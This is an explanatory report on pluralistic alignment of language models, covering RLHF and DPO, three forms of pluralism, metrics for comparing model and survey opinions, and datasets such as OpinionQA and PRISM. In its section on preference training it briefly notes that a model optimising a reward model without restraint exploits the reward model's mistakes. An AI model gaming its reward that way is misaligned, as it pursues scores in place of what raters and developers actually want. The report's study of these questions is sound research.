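# Aligning language models with the opinions of diverse groups: the limits of human annotation and synthetic data

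## What pluralistic alignment asks of a language model

Pluralistic alignment is the branch of AI alignment research that tries to make language models represent differences in human views instead of one averaged view. A language model is a program that predicts text and, after further training, answers questions and follows instructions. Alignment means making such a system act in line with human intentions and values. People disagree about much of what they ask these systems, from tax policy to how blunt a doctor should be, but most alignment work has assumed that everyone has the same preferences. Sorensen (2025) sets out to remove this simplification in *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models*.

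Removing it requires evidence of what different people think. Developers usually get that evidence by paying people to judge model responses or by having models generate the opinions. Paying people is expensive and draws on an unrepresentative pool of judges, while generated opinions may repeat the models' own errors.

### How preference training works

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It starts from a model that has only learned to predict the next piece of text, so the model continues a prompt rather than answering it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example from an open model, Llama 3.1 405B Base. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model produced George W. Bush's name, followed by rambling text about the governor of Florida, internet gambling law and plant breeders' rights.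 Developers therefore first train the model on questions paired with good answers, which teaches it the format of a conversation.

Next comes preference training. Developers sample two or more responses to a prompt from the model, and a person, called a rater, picks the better one. The prompt, the winner and the loser make one item of preference data. For InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model whose recipe became the template, raters ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, which yielded between six and 36 pairs. InstructGPT's reward model used about 33,000 prompts.

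Raters cannot judge every response that a model produces during training, so developers train a second model to predict their judgments. This reward model takes in a prompt and a response and puts out a single number, r. A formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 connects the numbers to the choices:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. If A scores one point more than B, the formula gives A a 73% chance, and a two-point lead raises that to 88%. Only the difference matters, so adding ten to every score doesn't change the probabilities. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. For each pair, the loss is −log P(winner preferred to loser), which is near zero when the winner has a much higher score and large when the loser has a much higher score.

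In the last step the language model writes responses to a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. The reward model is only a stand-in for what raters want, and a language model that chases its scores without restraint will exploit its mistakes. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and maximise

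average reward − β × (divergence from the starting model)

The divergence here is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, and β sets the strength of the penalty. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) gives the exact solution to this problem. In the best model, each response's probability is its starting probability multiplied by exp(r/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one.

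Rafailov and colleagues showed in 2023 that this solution can be rearranged to calculate the rewards from the trained model's probabilities. The reward of a response equals β times the logarithm of the ratio of its trained probability to its starting probability, plus a constant that is the same for every response to that prompt. The constant drops out of the Bradley–Terry formula, which depends only on differences between rewards. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) puts this expression into the loss and trains the language model directly on the raters' pairs, without a separate reward model.

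RLHF once made up nearly all of a model's training after the initial stage, but it is now one stage among several. Lambert describes the leading models of 2026 as going through many rounds of training, with a growing share of the computing power used for reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics. A program can't check answers to questions on which reasonable people differ, so developers still depend heavily on preference data for matters of taste and opinion.

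### Why one reward assumes one set of preferences

The Bradley–Terry formula includes the two responses and, through the reward model, the prompt, but not the rater. Suppose that 60 of 100 raters prefer response A on a contested question and 40 prefer response B. The fitted scores then differ by about 0.41, the natural logarithm of 60/40. They would differ by the same amount if all 100 raters were nearly indifferent and each leaned slightly towards A, so the reward does not distinguish a divided group from a uniformly hesitant one. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, object that fitting an "average" preference this way discards variation between people as noise, even though that variation is information.

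Optimisation can then widen the gap. If the starting model gives A and B equal probability and β is 1, the exact solution reproduces the raters' split, 60% for A. With β at 0.1, the odds in favour of A rise from 1.5 to 1 to about 58 to 1 (1.5¹⁰), and the model gives A 98% of the time. This can happen even if nobody judged the minority's answer unacceptable. DPO has the same property because it uses the same formula and the same penalty.

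Averaging is useful when a system must choose one action, because it needs some way to combine judgments, as Wu and Bodhwani (2026) acknowledge in their survey, *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) attributes much of the reliance on averaging to incentives. Developers could combine feedback in ways that preserve disagreement, but the demand for consistent products that work at scale favours one coherent pattern of responses. The average also depends on who the raters are and what instructions they receive. In *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out that raters' social positions shape the judgments a model learns from, and that a project manager or client often decides which values the raters should put first.

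### Three forms of pluralism

Sorensen and colleagues define three possible targets for developers to use instead of an averaged answer. Wu and Bodhwani illustrate them with an invented example about whether a city should expand car-free streets. Half of the residents want a broad expansion, 30% want an expansion with exemptions, and 20% want to keep current access.

**Overton pluralism** means that a single answer sets out the range of views that people hold or find defensible. A resident who asked about the streets would read the case for each of the three positions. The name comes from the "Overton window" in political science, the range of policies that the public finds acceptable at a given time. To define the idea precisely, Sorensen and colleagues distinguish correct answers from reasonable ones. An answer is correct if someone can conclusively verify it, or if the overwhelming majority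 of people from all backgrounds would agree with it. It is reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if sizeable parts of the population agree with it. The window for a question is the set of all its reasonable answers, and an Overton-pluralistic model gives all of them and no others.

Someone has to decide which views fall inside the window. Sorensen and colleagues suggest surveying people for answers, grouping similar ones, and polling again on which are reasonable, with a minimum level of support for inclusion. If the minimum were a quarter of the city, the answer would omit the residents who want to keep current access, but if it were one person in a hundred, a fringe proposal might get as much space as the position of half the city. Stating how much support each view has would reduce this false balance, though the models of 2024 were poor at conveying it. An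 evaluator also has to check for both omitted and invented views. Wu and Bodhwani therefore pair coverage, the fraction of people's actual views that appear in the answer, with validity, the fraction of the views in the answer that people actually support. A model can raise its coverage by listing more positions, but its validity falls if nobody holds them.

Modular Pluralism (Feng et al., 2024) combines a base model with several community-specific models to produce answers of this kind, and needs another model to summarise the result. In *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026) use RLHF to train one small model to produce such answers on its own. Preference training can therefore support pluralism, provided the reward favours a range of views over a single popular one.

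**Steerable pluralism** means that the model answers faithfully from whatever perspective the user specifies. The perspective may be a value, a school of thought, a culture or a demographic group. If a user asks the model to prioritize access for people with limited mobility, it should reason about car-free streets from that priority throughout its answer. Sorensen and colleagues argue that if a model is aligned so firmly to one outlook that instructions cannot shift it, it is of little use to people with a different outlook. They also recognize that developers will want to exclude some perspectives, such as hate speech, which again raises the problem of where to draw the line.

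Telling a model to answer from a group's perspective can change its answer without making it faithful to that group's views. A model told to answer as a 70-year-old might produce a caricature of an angry motorist, when a survey would have found people of that age divided much like everyone else. Wu and Bodhwani therefore ask for independent evidence from the people concerned that the instruction moves the answer towards what they think, not merely away from the default. They recommend including questions on which groups hardly differ, because a model that relies on stereotypes will produce a false difference there. Members of a group seldom all agree, so when the stated perspective is that of a population rather than a single principle, a faithful answer may have to be a range.

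**Distributional pluralism** means that the model gives each answer as often as a stated population does. Asked a thousand times to pick one position on the streets, the model would choose broad expansion about 500 times, exemptions 300 times and current access 200 times. Wu and Bodhwani write the condition as

P_M(y | x, g) ≈ P_H(y | x, g)

The model should give each answer to a question with a probability close to the share of the reference population that gives it, which is itself estimated from a sample. Researchers can measure the gap with several statistical distances. This property suits people who want a model to stand in for a population, for instance to try out a survey before paying for it. It suits an assistant less well, because a user who asks once gets a single position chosen at random, and a common opinion comes up often even if it is harmful. For many open-ended questions,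 nobody has counted how often people give each answer, so the model has no human distribution to match.

Ordinary alignment training seems to work against this third property. Text prediction rewards a model for reproducing answers in the proportions in which people write them, but preference training does not. Sorensen and colleagues compared several models before and after alignment training with survey answers from the United States, Japan and Germany. On a scale where zero means identical distributions, Llama 2 13B's distance from the American answers rose from 0.37 to 0.53, and Gemma 7B's rose from 0.36 to 0.52. Every model moved further from all three countries, although GPT-3 barely moved for two of them. On a personality questionnaire, GPT-3 moved closer to the human answers, but the researchers could not confirm that its two versions were a true before-and-after pair. These were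 multiple-choice tests of models that are now old. In a later dissertation, Sorensen found that instruction tuning reduced both steerability and the match to human distributions. The dissertation also presents a training method, Spectrum Tuning, that improves instruction-following and several kinds of pluralism together, so a model can be made usable without this loss.

The three forms can conflict. A model that lists all three positions every time satisfies Overton pluralism but doesn't reproduce how often survey respondents hold each one. Even if a model does reproduce the 50–30–20 split, it may still argue badly from the standpoint of a wheelchair user. Sorensen and colleagues doubt that one model can always satisfy all the definitions, and they treat each as suited to different uses. Readers therefore learn little from a claim that a model is "pluralistic" unless its maker specifies which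 form is meant.

### Whose views count

The maker also has to specify the reference population, the set of people whose views define success. The 50–30–20 split described the whole city, and shopkeepers or suburban commuters might divide quite differently. Wu and Bodhwani sort reference populations into three classes: a whole population, a country or region, and a subgroup that shares one or more social traits, such as age or religion. The class depends on the researcher's comparison. A survey of French adults counts as a whole population when they are treated as one body, but as a country when the researcher compares France with Germany or tells the model to answer for France. Wu and Bodhwani regard personalisation, which fits a model to one user's tastes, as a related but separate problem, because success with an individual does not show that a system represents disagreement in a wider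 population.

A population's shares are the average of its groups' shares, weighted by size, as long as the groups do not overlap and leave nobody out. A model can therefore be right about the population but wrong about its groups. Suppose that half of the city lives in the centre and half in the suburbs, and that 80% of the centre but only 20% of the suburbs want more car-free streets. A model that swaps the two groups' figures still gives the correct 50% for the whole city, but it is wrong by 60 percentage points about each half. Wu and Bodhwani use these figures, for two unnamed groups, to show that this error is possible, but they do not report a real model that made it.

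Each trait used to define a group divides the survey sample further, so a subgroup such as women aged 30 to 39 without a degree may contain too few respondents for a reliable estimate. A model that closely fits such estimates may be learning sampling noise. Developers who care about small groups therefore need much more data than those who care about the national total, which is a large part of why the supply of opinion data matters.

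Three forms of pluralism and three classes of reference population make nine combinations. Wu and Bodhwani looked for evidence on each in work that was public by 14 October 2026. Of the 70 works they collected on pluralistic alignment or close to it, 29 met their requirement of a stated form of pluralism and a human reference population with real data behind it. Some tested more than one combination, so the 29 papers give 38 entries.

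| Form of pluralism | Whole population | Country or region | Subgroup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overton | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Steerable | 0 | 7 | 9 |
| Distributional | 3 | 10 | 5 |

None of the 29 eligible papers tested whether a model covers the range of views within a particular country or subgroup. In the example of the streets, researchers have worked on listing the positions that the city's residents as a whole find defensible, and on estimating what share of suburban residents holds each one. The papers don't show whether a model can list the positions that suburban residents themselves find defensible. This matters because a view can be respectable in one community and unthinkable in another, and a single list for everyone hides the difference. Wu and Bodhwani propose a benchmark that would put the same contested question to several well-sampled groups and record which positions each group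 considers relevant or defensible.

The zero for steering towards a whole population is less informative, because an instruction to adopt a general viewpoint often doesn't specify a population. The counts also depend on strict rules applied by a single coder, whose work no one else checked, and they describe only this collection of papers, not the whole field. Work on Overton pluralism is still scarce when only peer-reviewed papers are counted, with 2 entries compared with 10 for steerable and 12 for distributional pluralism.

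### Four sources of opinion data

For any of the nine combinations, a developer needs records of what the people in question think. Traditionally, these come from raters. A rater's choice is direct evidence of a preference, but only among the candidate responses, so raters can't choose a view that none of the responses expresses.

Language models can replace human raters. A synthetic respondent is a language model told to answer a survey as a person with given traits, and a set of them is called a silicon sample. In synthetic preference data, a model writes the responses, chooses between them, or does both. Such data costs far less than human data. Lambert reports that it performs about as well as human preference data in academic work, while the leading laboratories still guard their human data as a competitive advantage. However, good performance on general tasks does not establish that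 synthetic data represents opinions accurately. Wu and Bodhwani stress that a plausible invented person is not a sampled respondent, and that generating many of them does not show how common any view is.

In a well-designed survey, everyone in a sample chosen to resemble a population answers the same questions. This directly measures the share of people who give each answer, with an error that statisticians can estimate. But a survey covers only the questions its designers thought to ask, and its respondents tick an option, whereas a language model has to write a reply.

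The remaining source is behaviour, such as what people click on, watch, share or buy. These records accumulate without anyone having to ask questions, and they can cover far more people than a survey does. However, engagement does not imply endorsement. Someone who reads an article about car-free streets to the end may be planning to vote for them or may be furious at the idea.

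## Measuring how closely a model matches a population's opinions

Survey questions with fixed answers can test a model's distributional pluralism. A researcher asks the model each question and measures the share of its answers that goes to each option. The human shares come from the survey, usually weighted to correct for groups who respond less often. Statisticians call the shares of answers to a single question its marginal distribution. The researcher calculates the distance between the model's shares and the human shares for each question, then averages the distances over many questions.

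### Three distances

Suppose a survey asks people how much they worry about crime, and 53.8% answer "a great deal", 34.0% "a fair amount", 8.2% "not much" and 3.9% "not at all". Suppose also that a model answers "a great deal" every time.

**Total variation** is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of shares:

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(y) − Q(y)|

Total variation is the fraction of answers that would have to change for the two distributions to match. It ranges from 0, for identical distributions, to 1, for distributions with no answer in common. The model gives "a great deal" about 46 percentage points too often, so the total variation is about 0.46.

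**Jensen–Shannon divergence** builds on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the same quantity that keeps a model near its starting point in preference training. The Kullback–Leibler divergence becomes infinite when one distribution gives some probability to an answer and the other gives it none, which happens easily with a model that repeats itself. The Jensen–Shannon version avoids this by comparing each distribution with M, the average of the two:

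JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)

With logarithms to base 2, it also ranges from 0 to 1, and here it is 0.28. Some researchers report its square root, which would be 0.53, so Wu and Bodhwani ask authors to state which quantity and which base they use.

**Wasserstein distance** takes the order of the options into account. If everyone in a population worried "a great deal", total variation would treat a model that always said "a fair amount" as no better than one that always said "not at all". The Wasserstein distance is the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, where work means the share moved multiplied by the number of steps it moves. To match the survey, the model's answers must move as follows:

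0.340 × 1 + 0.082 × 2 + 0.039 × 3 = 0.621

The largest possible distance on a four-option question is three steps. Dividing the distance by 3 gives 0.207, and subtracting that from 1 gives a score of about 0.79.

A score of 0.79 seems good for a model that always gives the same answer. The table compares this model with three other hypothetical models on the same question.

| Model's answers | Total variation | Jensen–Shannon divergence | Wasserstein distance ÷ 3 | Score |
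|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "a great deal" | 0.46 | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.79 |
| Always "a fair amount" | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.23 | 0.77 |
| Each option a quarter of the time | 0.38 | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| Always "not at all" | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.21 |

A model that always gives an answer held by only a third of people still scores 0.77. Which model ranks higher also depends on the distance measure. By Wasserstein distance, the model that always says "a great deal" is closer to the population than one that spreads its answers evenly, but it is farther by total variation and Jensen–Shannon divergence. A score therefore needs a baseline, such as the score of a model that spreads its answers evenly or of one human group compared with another.

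A model can score close to a population and still leave out one of its opinions. Wu and Bodhwani imagine a group that splits 70%, 20% and 10% over three answers, and a model that predicts 70%, 30% and 0%. The total variation is only 0.1, yet the model never gives the answer that one person in ten gives. In the earlier example of the model that swaps the views of the city centre and the suburbs, the total variation is zero for the whole city but 0.6 for each half.

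### The OpinionQA scores

The score in the table comes from OpinionQA, a dataset that Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, built from 15 polls by the Pew Research Center. It has 1,498 questions, with answers from the American public as a whole and from 60 demographic groups. For a question with N options, the alignment between two distributions is

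1 − (Wasserstein distance) / (N − 1)

averaged over all the questions. Refusals have no place on an ordered scale, so Santurkar and colleagues compared them separately. They placed a final hedging option, such as "about the same", at the average position of the others.

**Representativeness** is the alignment between human answers and the answers a model gives when the prompt contains only the question. It can be measured for the whole public or for one group. No model can get a perfect score of 1 for every group, because the groups disagree.

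**Steerability** is a model's alignment with a group when it is prompted to answer as a member of that group. Santurkar and colleagues specified the group through an answer to an earlier survey question, a short biographical statement, or an instruction to pretend to be a member. For each question, the formula uses whichever prompt produced answers closest to the human ones. This makes the estimate generous, because someone without the survey results could not know which prompt to choose.

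As a baseline, Santurkar and colleagues measured how closely the opinions of each of the 60 groups matched those of the whole public. Every group matched the public better than any of the nine models they tested. Most of the models were about as far from the public as Democrats are from Republicans on climate change.

### Reading out a model's answers

Calculating any of these distances assumes that a model has a definite set of answer shares. Researchers obtain these shares in several ways, and the results differ widely depending on the method.

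OpinionQA used the probabilities that a model assigns to the answer options. A language model calculates a probability for every possible next piece of text, so a researcher can label the options A to D, ask for a letter, and record the probabilities of the four letters. The researcher then rescales these to add up to one and treats them as the model's answer shares. A researcher can instead ask the same question many times and count the replies, or ask the model to state the percentages directly.

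In *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024) compared option probabilities, stated percentages and samples of 30 answers written in a single run. They told the models which group to represent, and averaged the total variation distance over questions about American politics, global issues and interest in books. For GPT-4 the distance was 0.229 with stated percentages, 0.278 with runs of 30 answers and 0.550 with option probabilities. Giving every option an equal share would have produced a distance of 0.363, which is better than GPT-4's option probabilities but clearly worse than its stated percentages.

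A simpler experiment suggests why. Meister and colleagues told models a coin's chance of landing heads and asked them to simulate a flip. The option probabilities were far from the chance stated in the prompt, but the stated percentages and the runs of 30 flips came much closer. A model can thus have the right information about a distribution and still fail to draw answers from it. On the opinion questions, using runs of answers instead of stated percentages increased the error by 9% for GPT-3.5 and by 44% for Claude 3 Opus. Part of that increase is due to chance, because even 30 draws from the true human distribution would differ from it by 0.115 on average. Meister and colleagues advise anyone who needs simulated answers to have the model state the percentages and then draw from them with a random number generator.

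Asking a model to state percentages is not always the most accurate method. Pavlovic and Poesio (2024), in *Understanding The Effect Of Temperature On Alignment With Human Opinions*, asked GPT-3.5 whether short texts were offensive or abusive, using about 100 texts from each of three datasets. The model's stated percentages had an average total variation distance of 0.36, 0.20 and 0.36 from the human judgments. Sampling its answer ten times, at a setting that makes its choices more random, reduced this to 0.12, 0.10 and 0.22. Most of the improvement came from texts on which all the human raters agreed, because the stated percentages seldom reflected full agreement. Meister and colleagues, by contrast, had selected many of their questions because groups disagreed about them. The best method may therefore depend on how divided people are, although Pavlovic and Poesio tested only one model and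 had as few as two raters for some texts.

The order and labels of the answer options also affect how models respond. In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) asked 43 models 25 questions from the American Community Survey, a large government survey. They compared the probabilities the models gave each option with the answers of about 3.2 million people. All the models were biased towards or against whichever option was labelled A, and the smaller ones often chose it almost every time. With GPT-2, swapping "male" and "female" in the question about sex could turn a mostly male simulated population into a mostly female one.

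Survey researchers deal with order effects by shuffling the options, so Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues averaged each model's answers over the possible orders. The answers of base models, which have had no training beyond text prediction, then became almost perfectly even on every question. They were close to an even split both on sex, where Americans do divide about equally, and on whether the respondent gave birth in the past year, where very few Americans answer yes. This pattern would be expected if a model responds to the letters labeling the options. A model that always picks A, for example, gives each answer equally often, because each answer is labeled A in an equal share of the orders.

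Models with further training varied more from question to question, but they too were closer to an even split than to the American population. GPT-4 came nearest to the human answers, but was closer to them than to an even split on only 6 of the 25 questions. These questions mostly ask for facts about a person's own life, which a model doesn't have, so they are a harsh test of whether it has picked up public opinion. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also examined opinion surveys, and their results affect OpinionQA, as discussed below.

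All these methods also rely on multiple-choice questions, and Santurkar and colleagues left open whether a model that leans one way on such questions also does so in conversation.

### What single-question scores miss

People who support one policy may tend to oppose another, and a model can match the level of support for each policy without reproducing that correlation. Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, tested for this with the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about politics, religion, family and morals.

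Williams and colleagues steered a small model, Phi-3 Mini, towards ten groups, including women, conservatives, Germans and people in the Middle East. They compared two methods. Persona prompting instructs the model to answer as a member of the group. OpinionGPT is a set of versions of the model, which its developers had trained on posts from online forums where members of each group answer questions. Williams and colleagues collected 500 answers per group to each of 193 questions. In eight of the ten groups, OpinionGPT came closer than persona prompting to the share of people who gave each answer to individual questions.

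To look for patterns, Williams and colleagues left out 18 questions whose options have no order and calculated each group's average answer to the rest. Two questions are positively correlated if the groups that score high on one also tend to score high on the other. They calculated the correlation for every pair of questions, which gave one table for the human groups and another for the simulated ones. They then measured how well the two tables agreed, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

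| Source of the answers | Agreement across pairs of questions | Agreement across pairs of topics |
|---|---|---|
| OpinionGPT | 0.09 | −0.02 |
| Persona prompts | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| Human answers with the links between questions scrambled | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| One random half of the human respondents against the other | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Comparing halves of the human sample shows that the survey data are easily good enough to reveal the patterns. Both steering methods missed nearly all of them, and the method that did better on single questions did worse on these patterns. For pairs of questions, the typical gap between human and simulated correlations was slightly smaller with OpinionGPT, but its results were still far from the human data.

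Persona prompts made answers more uniform than those of real people, often reducing a group to one stereotyped reply, while OpinionGPT often exaggerated disagreement within a group. A larger model might do better in every respect. The correlations describe differences between ten group averages, so they don't show whether a simulated individual would hold a believable combination of views, which matters when models are used in place of survey respondents.

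Meister and colleagues found a similar caricature in their questions about how likely someone was to read a given book. Models told to respond as Democrats answered "very likely" 25% of the time, compared with 12% for real Democrats, and "very unlikely" 13% of the time, compared with 33%. Showing the models the group's real answers to five similar questions narrowed the gap considerably.

### Whose views the early models reflected

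Santurkar and colleagues tested models that OpenAI and AI21 Labs offered in 2022 and early 2023. The base models came closest to the opinions of people with low incomes, moderates, and Protestants or Roman Catholics. OpenAI's models trained with human feedback came closer to those of liberal, well-educated and wealthy people. For text-davinci-003, the most recent of these, alignment was 0.72 with liberals and 0.66 with the very conservative. None of the models closely matched the opinions of people aged 65 and over, widowed people or frequent churchgoers.

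Feedback training had also removed most of the variety in the model's answers. On a typical question, text-davinci-003 gave more than 99% of the probability to one option. Its approval of Joe Biden also exceeded 99%, which no real group of Democrats would reach. Someone who compared only the most common answers would have concluded that the model matched Democrats well. When Santurkar and colleagues steered the models towards 22 groups on 500 contentious questions, most models improved a little for every group, but they still matched the same groups poorly.

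GlobalOpinionQA, which Durmus and colleagues released in 2023, applied the same idea to countries. It draws on the World Values Survey and Pew's Global Attitudes Surveys. The version that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues analysed has about 2,300 questions and covers 60 national populations. Durmus and colleagues found that models tended to reflect Western opinions most closely.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest that some of these results reflect how evenly each group's answers are spread across the options. A model whose answers are nearly even will seem most aligned with whichever group is most evenly divided. In the Pew data, people with low incomes, moderates, and Protestants and Catholics have the most even answers in their categories, while people over 65 and widowed people are among those with the least even answers. The same relationship between evenness and apparent alignment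 held across the countries in GlobalOpinionQA. Shuffling the options, which Santurkar and colleagues had done as a check, doesn't remove this problem because the model's answers stay nearly even.

This is consistent with two OpinionQA results. Among the nine models, the base model ada had the highest alignment with every income group and every ideological group, and it was the only one that steering did not improve. Both results would follow if ada gave roughly even answers, largely regardless of the question. The explanation works less well for text-davinci-003, whose answers were far from even. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suspect that order and label effects also explain the apparent shift of feedback-trained models towards liberal and wealthy groups. They show that Llama 2 70B Chat, which had seemed to be an exception to their rule, no longer was one after shuffling.

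### Whose views recent models reflect

The most detailed recent evidence comes from *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (Wightman, Bied and De Bie, 2026), a Ghent University study. It compared ten commercial models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4, with 50,116 people in 29 European countries and Israel who answered the European Social Survey in 2023 and 2024. The comparison used 47 questions on trust, climate change, gender equality, the rights of gay people and personal values.

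Wightman and colleagues asked each model every question 20 times, in English, and kept its most frequent answer. They then measured the distance between that answer and each respondent's. If a model answers 4 on a five-point scale and a respondent answers 2, the answers are two steps apart out of five options, so the score for that question is 1 − 2/5 = 0.6. A respondent's alignment is their average score over all the questions, and a group's alignment is the average over its members.

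This score compares a single answer from the model with the answers of many people, so it does not test distributional pluralism. The answer with the smallest average distance from a population's answers is the median, so a model that always gave the median answer would get the highest possible score for the population as a whole. This matters for interpreting the overall scores, which ranged from 0.58 for GPT-5.5 to 0.75 for Claude Opus 4.7. The two highest-scoring models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Mistral Large, both tended to choose the middle of the scale. When Wightman and colleagues resampled the models' answers, the overall scores shifted noticeably but the differences between groups stayed much the same, so the group differences are the more reliable result.

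Those differences favour people who are better off. Alignment rose with education, income and occupational class, and was 0.039 higher among the people most comfortable with their household income than among the least comfortable. The gap was larger for religion, with Protestants about 0.05 above Muslims and Eastern Orthodox Christians. Muslims had the lowest alignment of any social group. Women were 0.01 above men. Unexpectedly, people on farms and in the countryside matched the models better than city dwellers did, and people who spent almost no time online matched them about as well as the heaviest internet users. Some models matched young people better than old people, while others did the reverse.

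The gaps between countries were even larger. Sweden had the highest alignment and Bulgaria the lowest, with a difference of 0.09, or a little under half a step per question on a five-point scale. Bulgarians and Swedes differ in income, education and religion, so Wightman and colleagues reweighted each country's sample to match the social make-up of the whole survey. The gaps hardly changed. For GPT-5.5, the standard deviation of the countries' scores fell from 0.0249 to 0.0241. For most models, country alone explained between 15% and 22% of the differences between individuals, at least as much as all 15 social traits together. Country and traits combined explained between 28% and 43%, depending on the model.

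Uneven use of the scale could distort these comparisons, because people who favour the ends of a scale will be far from any model that favours the middle. Wightman and colleagues checked for this and concluded that it does not account for their main findings, though it may contribute to them, especially for Claude Opus 4.7 and Mistral Large. The content of the questions probably matters too. Several are about equality for women and gay people, and most models either support equal rights or decline to answer, which would put religious and conservative respondents further from the models.

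Refusals also limit the evidence. Claude Opus 4.7 gave no valid answer to about a fifth of the prompts, and the main analysis leaves out eight question wordings that at least one model never answered. Most of the omitted wordings were about controversial topics or particular institutions, so the group comparisons provide the least evidence on some of the subjects people disagree about most.

The 20 repetitions also show how much these models' answers still vary. Claude Opus 4.6 gave the same answer all 20 times on 77% of the questions it answered, GPT-5.5 on 54% and DeepSeek V4 on 15%. This variation doesn't necessarily resemble human disagreement, but a model that never varies cannot reproduce the share of people who give each answer in a divided population.

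How much country matters depends on what the survey asks. For most models, country explained much less of the variation on the 21 questions about abstract personal values, such as the importance of helping others or following rules. For the GPT, DeepSeek and Mistral Medium models, it explained less of the variation on these questions than social traits did. A developer who wants to reduce disparities in basic values would therefore do better to start with traits such as religion or education, while one concerned with climate policy or trust in institutions has more reason to start with countries.

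## Who gives the feedback and how their backgrounds shape it

A reward model learns to score responses as its raters would, so developers who want a model to match a population's opinions more closely can start by choosing raters who represent that population. An unrepresentative pool of raters does more harm the more people's backgrounds affect their judgments.

### Early rater pools

OpenAI hired 40 contractors to rate responses for InstructGPT, and 19 of them answered a survey about themselves. More than four in ten of those 19 lived in the Philippines or Bangladesh, and 14 were under 35. Anthropic's early raters were all Americans. For one assistant, 28 people supplied more than 80% of the feedback. Anthropic also recruited 324 people to try to provoke a model into harmful answers for a separate "red-teaming" dataset, and 115 of them answered demographic questions. *The PRISM Alignment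 Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) compares these groups with a much larger one of its own.

| | InstructGPT | Anthropic assistant | Anthropic red-teaming | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People who gave demographic details | 19 | 28 | 115 | 1,500 |
| Living in the United States | 17% | 100% | 100% | 26% |
| White | 32% | 68% | 82% | 65% |
| With a university degree | 89% | 71% | 64% | 59% |
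| Aged 65 or over | 0% | 0% | 2% | 7% |

The three company pools date from 2022 and are weak evidence of who rates responses for today's models. The leading laboratories keep their preference data private, so they have little reason to publish details of their raters.

### What PRISM recorded

Most preference datasets record which response won but little about the person who chose it. Kirk and colleagues built PRISM to record both. In late 2023 they recruited 1,500 people, born in 75 countries, through Prolific, a website where researchers pay people to take part in studies. Each person filled in a survey about their background, values and how they thought a language model should behave. All but 104 then talked to models.

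Kirk and colleagues asked each participant to have six conversations: two about anything, two about something important to them, and two about something people in their community disagree on. Up to four of 21 models answered the opening message. The participant rated each answer by moving a slider between "Terrible" and "Perfect". The software stored the position as a number from 1 to 100 but did not display it, so that people would not anchor on their earlier scores. The conversation then continued with the highest-rated model. This produced 8,011 conversations with 68,371 rated responses.

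Unlike a choice between two answers, a slider captures how strongly someone prefers one of them. But people use sliders differently. One participant's 70 may express the same satisfaction as another's 50, which makes averages across people harder to interpret.

PRISM includes samples from the United States and the United Kingdom that Prolific matched to census figures on age, sex and ethnicity. Elsewhere, Kirk and colleagues were limited to the people available on Prolific, where all 6,584 eligible workers in Africa lived in South Africa. Although the participants came from 75 countries, 42% were born in the United States or the United Kingdom, and many countries had only one participant. The participants included 31 Muslims and five Hindus. About 99% of the text is in English. PRISM is therefore much better at showing that raters differ than at measuring what people in most of the world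 prefer. It provides especially little evidence about Muslims, the group that recent models matched least well in the Ghent University study of Europeans.

People's backgrounds somewhat influenced what they talked about. Women and non-binary people raised gender and LGBTQ+ issues more often than men did, older people asked more about elections and travel, and Americans asked about abortion more than people from any other region. Kirk and colleagues tested many such links between a trait and a topic, and 11% were statistically significant, compared with the about 1% expected by chance. Still, people from different backgrounds often asked similar questions. For instance, seven religious and seven non-religious participants asked whether God exists. People who asked the same question still disagreed about which answers were good.

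The ranking of the 21 models also depended on who rated them. Compared with their overall positions, Google's PaLM 2 fell four places among Americans, Llama 7B fell seven places among people from Asia, and Mistral 7B rose seven places among people from Africa. Some of this movement is probably noise. Kirk and colleagues found that rankings from random samples of 100 participants varied a great deal, and PRISM has only 60 people born in Asia and 118 born in Africa.

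The models' rankings also depended on the subject of the conversation. Zephyr 7B, a small open model, did well in conversations about controversial subjects and poorly in unguided ones, while Claude 2 did the reverse. OpenAI's GPT models ranked lower in PRISM than when Kirk and colleagues applied the same method to Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare models. Chatbot Arena's visitors ask more about coding and other practical tasks, so the difference in rankings may come from the questions, the people or both.

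### Panels that choose a model for everyone

Kirk and colleagues then tested whether the make-up of a panel of raters affects people outside it. Each panel chose one model for a whole population, the one with the highest average rating among its members. The researchers drew random panels of 10, 20, 50 and 100 people from the representative US sample, as well as panels of 100 men, 100 white people and 100 people aged 45 or over.

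They measured how well each choice served the whole US sample and three groups within it: people who were not men, people who were not white, and people under 45. One measure of this "welfare" was the average rating the group gave the chosen model. The other was how often members of the group rated it highest among the models that answered their opening message.

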